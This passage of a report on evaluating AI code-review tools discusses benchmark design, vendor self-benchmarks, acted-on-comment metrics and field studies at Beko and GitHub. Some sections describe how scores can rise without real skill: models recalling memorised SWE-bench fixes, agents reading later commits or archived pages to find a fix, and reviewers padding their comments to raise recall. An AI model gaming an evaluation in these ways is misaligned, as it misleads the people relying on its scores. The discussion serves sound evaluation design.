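A low vote share can also mean either that the other engineers considered the problem and accepted it, or that they never noticed it. If only one of the five knows enough about servers to spot a serious weakness, that weakness gets a fifth of the weight of one that all five notice. Builders can separate the two cases by collecting everyone's findings before asking all five to vote on the full list. The experts in FindTheFlaws mostly worked independently, so its ambiguous sentences probably include both disputes and oversights.

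Weighting by severity puts X ahead, which seems right for this design, but the result depends on the scale. If the engineers had rated the same problems 3, 2 and 1, the two reviewers would have tied at 0.50. Experts can also disagree about severity, and an expert who thinks the order of the steps is fine would rate that problem zero.

SWE-Lancer's manager tasks show that weighting can change which model ranks higher. Each task carries the sum that was paid for the work, and the benchmark reports how much a model "earns" through its correct choices. GPT-5 without access to the code made 117 correct choices and the much smaller Qwen3-8B made 92, but Qwen3-8B earned $105,750 and GPT-5 earned $99,875. The payments reflect the price of the work, not the harm that a bad choice would do, so it isn't clear that ranking models by earnings is better than ranking them by number of correct choices.

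## Does a high score mean a useful reviewer?

A team that picks a reviewer by its benchmark score expects similar results on its own code. It may not get them if the model had memorized the benchmark's bugs, looked up the fixes, or made so many comments that one was bound to be right. The company that sells the reviewer may also have designed the test. Even a reviewer that finds real flaws can be of little help to the people who read its comments.

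### Higher scores without better flaw-finding

Most benchmarks of real bugs use popular public projects, whose bug reports and fixes end up in models' training data. Anthropic's test of logic bugs showed that recent models can recall many older bugs without seeing the code. CR-Bench-v2 may be especially affected by this because its bugs come from SWE-bench. Kilo, which makes a coding agent, says that OpenAI recommended developers stop reporting SWE-bench scores and that leading models had memorised the official fixes. A model that remembers a fix can more easily find the bug when it reviews the change that introduced it.

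Private code avoids this problem. Yang and colleagues are certain that no model has trained on the private part of CRBugBench. Newer models still tended to beat older ones there, and memory of public bugs can't explain that. But outsiders can't run the private tasks or check the answer key. Private code also differs from public code in other ways, so the lower scores on it don't show how much memory helped on the public tasks.

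Another option is to use changes made after the models' training ended. But newer models may have been trained on those changes, so the items have to be replaced, and scores from different months aren't comparable if the items have changed. Using only recent changes also excludes the flaws that take longest to discover. Half of CRBugBench's public tasks depend on a bug report filed after the merge, and a pull request from last week doesn't have one yet.

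An agent that can search a project may find a flaw by reading its later fix rather than by reviewing the code. A copy of a Git project normally contains its whole history, including changes made after the version under review. If the builders only reset the files of the subscription-reminder program to the day of the review, an agent could list the later commits and read one titled "Include customers with exactly seven days left". Yang and colleagues delete the later history and keep the earlier history, which a human reviewer would also have had. This sacrifices little realism, but every task needs its own working copy of the project. The team dropped tasks whose copies failed to build, so projects that are hard to set up are probably under-represented.

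Blocking the web removes another way for agents to look up the fix, but it also removes documentation and other material that a reviewer could fairly use. Claude Opus 5 found the yt-dlp bug partly by fetching archived web pages. Yang and colleagues audited the runs afterwards, which leaves agents freer to work normally, but an audit can miss cases where an agent looked up the fix.

Builders can also withhold the labels, as AWS did with its Deception Benchmark, but then outsiders can't check them. GitHub lets users inspect ReviewBench's test data, which makes mistakes easier to find. However, developers can then tune their tools to those 219 pull requests, and future models may train on them.

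Tuning to a test is normal in product development. Qodo's *AI Code Review Benchmarks* describes how CodeRabbit, a competitor, keeps 25 difficult pull requests for testing its own reviewer and tuned GPT-5.1 to address the failures it found on them. That may well have improved the product, but the score on those 25 pull requests no longer shows how the reviewer would do on new code.

When only recall counts, the easiest way to score higher is to comment more. A cap on the number of comments limits this, but it also discards real findings. These are the shares of CRBugBench's public bugs that two models found under different caps, averaged over bugs caught before and after the merge:

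| Findings counted | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 36% |
| 3 | 63% | 47% |
| 5 | 72% | 48% |
| 10 | 77% | 48% |

The benchmark's cap of five findings lowers Opus 5's score by about five percentage points, because it excludes bugs that the model found but ranked lower. It barely affects Opus 4.6's score, because that model seldom writes more than five findings. A cap lowers scores more when items have many flaws. AACR-Bench averages 7.5 entries per pull request, so a reviewer limited to five comments could find at most two thirds of them. Even with the cap, a reviewer with one good finding can add four guesses without lowering its score.

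### Fifty pull requests and their changing answer key

Many of the scores that buyers see come from companies that sell AI review, and several of those scores go back to the same small dataset. In July 2025 the vendor Greptile tested review tools on 50 pull requests from five well-known open-source projects. It found these pull requests by tracing known bug fixes back to the changes that introduced the bugs. A tool got credit if one of its comments caught the known bug, and its other comments didn't affect the score. Greptile's own tool caught 82% of the bugs, 24 percentage points more than the next best.

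Augment, another vendor, went through the same pull requests by hand, added flaws that were missing from the key, and measured precision as well as recall. Augment's tool came first with an F1 of 59%, and Greptile's scored 45%. Martian, a research company that doesn't sell any of the tools it ranks, later used the collection in its own Code Review Bench. Qodo puts Martian's key at 173 entries. (The version that Kumar and colleagues used to compare planted and real bugs had 136.)

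Jai (2026), *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins*, presents the drop from 82% to 45% as evidence that results depend on who runs the test. The paper is a survey of vendor benchmarks, published by the code-review company DeepSource. Jai's conclusion seems right, but the drop could have occurred without anyone cheating. Jai doesn't specify whether the 45% is recall or F1, and even if both figures were recall, they would be shares of different lists of flaws.

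Suppose a tool finds 41 of the 50 original bugs, or 82%. If the builders add 123 entries, bringing the answer key to the size of Martian's, and the tool has found 37 of those, its recall falls to 78/173, or 45%, even though its comments are the same. The new entries may also matter less, because Greptile began with bugs that someone had thought worth fixing.

Jai looked at the benchmarks that vendors had published by February 2026 and found that every one of them had come first in its own test:

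| Vendor | What its benchmark contains | Its own tool's score |
|---|---|---|
| Greptile | 50 pull requests with one bug each, from 5 projects | 82% recall |
| Augment | the same collection with a larger key | 59% F1 |
| Propel | Augment's dataset | 64% F1 |
| Entelligence | 67 bugs from the same 5 projects | 47.2% F1 |
| Macroscope | 118 bugs from 45 projects | 48% detected |
| Qodo | 100 pull requests with 580 issues, from 8 projects | 60.1% F1 |

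Jai attributes this to the dozens of small decisions designers make, such as which projects to use and how to score a partial match. These decisions tend to suit the designers' own tools even when nobody intends it. Selective publication probably contributes too. A vendor whose tool came fourth would have little reason to publish the result, so published tests would favour their publishers even if each test were fair. The table also provides little independent evidence, since four of the six vendors tested on the same five projects.

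DeepSource has its own benchmark, as Jai acknowledges. It uses 165 publicly recorded security vulnerabilities, and Claude Opus 4.5 judges each finding without being shown which tool made it. DeepSource publishes the judged results, but no outsider had verified them when Jai wrote. To save time, the company left out vulnerabilities in files of 1,000 lines or more, which may have removed some of the harder cases.

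An independent host like Martian keeps vendors from designing the test, but they can still choose which results to advertise. In February 2026, Baz announced that it ranked first for precision. In July, Butler (2026) announced in *Greptile Ranks #1 on Martian's AI Code Review Benchmark* that Greptile led on precision and on F1, with an F1 of 60.8%. CodeRabbit has also advertised a first-place ranking. These claims can all be true because the vendors chose different measures and dates.

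### Scoring comments by what developers do

Those first places come from the online half of Martian's benchmark, which has no answer key. Martian collects comments that review tools have left on public GitHub projects and checks which ones developers acted on. CodeRabbit says this dataset contains hundreds of thousands of pull requests. CodeAnt AI points out that new ones keep arriving, so tools can't have memorised them in training. In the offline half, every tool reviews the same 50 pull requests.

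The share of comments that developers act on stands in for precision. It is a poor measure of whether comments are correct, though it does matter, because a comment that nobody acts on rarely improves the code. Of the five comments on the reminder program from the start, the author might accept three because each takes a few seconds: the correction for customers with exactly seven days left, the clearer name for `c`, and the error handling that the function already has. Stopping the nightly repeats requires a change to the database, so the author puts it off. The tool then scores 60%, although only two of the five comments name real flaws, and the comment about the repeats, probably the most important one, counts against it.

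Human comments have the same problem. Atlassian, which runs the code-hosting service Bitbucket, tunes its AI reviewer using a measure called CRR, which is apparently the share of comments that lead to a change in the code. Comments by its engineers score about 45%, and the AI reviewer's comments score between 40% and 45% after filtering. Unless more than half of the engineers' comments are wrong, many correct comments lead to no change.

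Sometimes no person decides whether to act on a review comment. Plushcap's *Code Review Bench*, a summary of Martian's analysis of more than 500,000 pull requests, distinguishes projects where people engage with AI reviews from those where nearly everything is automated. In a highly automated project, a change made after a review comment may show only that a coding agent follows such comments.

The tools also have different users. Suppose cautious projects act on 40% of all comments and highly automated ones on 80%, whatever their quality. A tool with four fifths of its comments in automated projects will score 72%, and an equally good tool with four fifths in cautious projects will score 48%. According to Qodo, Martian warns that direct comparisons between tools are unreliable for this kind of reason.

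Recall is even harder to measure, because nobody knows how many bugs those pull requests contain. Qodo reports that Martian uses the number of comments that developers acted on as a rough substitute. Greptile advertises a recall of 50.6%, but this can't be the share of all bugs it finds.

### Reviewers with and without AI help

Testing whether AI reviews help people find more flaws requires comparing people who get an AI review with people who don't. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) did this in a controlled experiment, reported in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*. Kamalı and colleagues' point about low-severity issues is based on this research. The experiment planted 48 issues in 12 small programs, six in Java and six in Python, and had 29 developers do 72 reviews. In a third of the reviews, the developer started with only the code. In another third, the developer also got a review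 by GPT-4. In the rest, the developer got a review that listed exactly the planted issues. The researchers had written this review themselves but presented it as AI-generated.

| | No AI review | GPT-4's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues found (median) | 50% | 50% | usually 100% |
| Issues reported, including others (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Time taken (median) | 37 minutes | 42 minutes | 50 minutes |
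| Confidence out of 5 (average) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

GPT-4's reviews led developers to report more issues but not more of the planted ones. Two other developers rated GPT-4's extra issues as less serious than the planted ones. The differences in time weren't statistically significant, so the experiment is stronger evidence that AI reviews didn't save time than that they wasted it.

The most likely reason for the lack of improvement is that developers looked mainly at the code GPT-4 had commented on. Its reviews contained 42% of the planted issues on average, and developers who started from them added few others. Together, the developers without AI help commented on 484 different lines, while those with GPT-4's reviews commented on 371. Participants in OpenAI's CriticGPT study showed a similar habit, although they were more thorough with a model's critiques than without.

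Tufano and colleagues therefore recommend showing the AI review only after the developer has inspected the code, but developers may not like that. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), by Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, describes a trial of two versions of a review assistant at the Swedish company WirelessCar. Developers generally preferred the version that presented an AI review at the start to the one that waited for questions, though their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

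The lack of improvement is uncertain. Tufano and colleagues warn that their sample may be too small, and in their regression, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of GPT-4's review runs from roughly halving the odds of finding a planted issue to roughly doubling them. "Severe" is also relative here, since most of the planted issues were things like duplicated code or misleading documentation. The two raters agreed only modestly on severity.

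GPT-4 is long out of date, but the third group suggests what a much better model would change. These developers received a complete review, kept nearly everything in it and submitted nearly all the planted issues. A model that finds more of the severe flaws should therefore lead developers to report more of them. But even this group saved no time, because they still had to read each comment and check it against the code. Their review also contained no false alarms, so a real review of the same length would probably take longer to check.

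### A review bot at a home-appliance company

Larger studies of working teams cannot use planted issues. In *Automated Code Review In Practice*, Cihan, Haratian and colleagues (2024) followed three software projects at Beko, a home appliance maker, before and after they adopted a review bot. The bot was a version of Qodo's open-source PR-Agent running GPT-4. It was in use for only 1,568 of the 4,335 pull requests in the study.

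Developers had to label what they did with each comment. They marked 73.8% of the bot's comments "resolved", meaning they had made the suggested change, and 21.3% "won't fix", meaning the comment was faulty or impossible to implement. Cihan and colleagues call the bot highly useful on this evidence. But they counted only 88 commits between the bot's comments and the first human comment, and 69 after a human comment. If these commits come from the same pull requests as the roughly 1,040 resolved comments, each commit addressed six or seven comments on average. That is possible, but Cihan and colleagues concede that some developers may have chosen "resolved" regardless of what they had done.

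The average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes. It rose in two projects and fell by about half in the third. Cihan and colleagues suggest that developers spent the extra time fixing what the bot had found, which would be worthwhile if the code improved. But they didn't track how many bugs reached users. They also had no comparison group of similar projects without the bot, so the slowdown may have had other causes, such as summer holidays.

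The bot didn't clearly replace human review. It averaged 3.65 comments per pull request, while human comments barely changed, from 0.31 to 0.28. In the project that got faster, though, human comments fell from 0.37 to 0.08. The bot may have raised the points that people used to raise, or people may have stopped looking for problems. One developer worried that reviewers would stop looking because they would assume the bot had flagged everything.

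Better models would probably reduce the share of faulty comments, but it isn't clear that they would speed up reviews. Microsoft (2025) claims that its AI review assistant, which covered more than 90% of the company's pull requests, helps engineers complete them sooner, but Microsoft also sells AI review. In Chen and Stratton's data, reviews got slower at firms that adopted coding agents, but those firms also had more code to review, so the data don't isolate the effect of AI review.

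### From a benchmark gain to a live product

GitHub has tested whether a higher benchmark score carries over to real pull requests. In the cheapest tier of Copilot code review, it replaced the single AI reviewer with an ensemble, which combines several independent model runs into one review. The ensemble did better on ReviewBench, so GitHub tried it with users. Help Net Security reports these changes relative to the single reviewer:

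- the share of comments that prompted a code change rose by 8%
- recall rose by 13.6%
- the cost per review fell by 8%

The comments also shifted from minor suggestions towards moderate and critical issues. The percentages are relative, so if half of the single reviewer's comments had prompted a change, 54% of the ensemble's would have.

This is direct evidence that a gain on a flaw-finding benchmark can predict a gain in use. But it is only one experiment, and GitHub built the benchmark, sells the product and chose which experiment to report. An AI model also judged which comments had prompted a change, and those judgements are uncertain.

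GitHub can't count the bugs that nobody found, so it measures recall by how much additional human review is still needed. People add less when the AI catches more, but also when they trust it too much. In Tufano and colleagues' experiment, reviewers mostly looked at the places the AI had flagged. By GitHub's measure, the Beko project where human comments fell to 0.08 per pull request would look like a success in either case.

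GitHub has since tested all three tiers of the product, the lower two on 1.4 million pull requests and the top one on 30,000 internal reviews at GitHub and Microsoft. Help Net Security gives these results:

| Tier | AI reviewers | Issues caught (GitHub's estimate) | Median cost | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | 4 | 57% | $0.19 | about 4 minutes |
| Balanced | 3, plus one that checks their findings | 61% | $1.18 | about 4 minutes |
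| Max | 8, plus one that checks their findings | 67% | $7.90 | 12 minutes |

Max costs about 42 times as much as Lite and catches ten percentage points more. Some of that difference may come from the code being reviewed, because Max reviewed only internal changes. Balanced had the highest share of comments that pointed to real issues, at 75%. Even Max leaves only about two findings per review, fewer than the bot at Beko did. This fits GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, which describes a shift from aiming simply for thoroughness in 2024 to aiming for a few comments that help developers finish.

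Help Net Security names GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 in connection with GitHub's benchmark tests, but names no models for the live experiments. Either way, the products are much newer than the GPT-4 tools in the two 2024 studies. But GitHub compared AI reviewers with one another, not with unaided people, so its figures can't show whether developers find more severe bugs with a current AI reviewer than without one.
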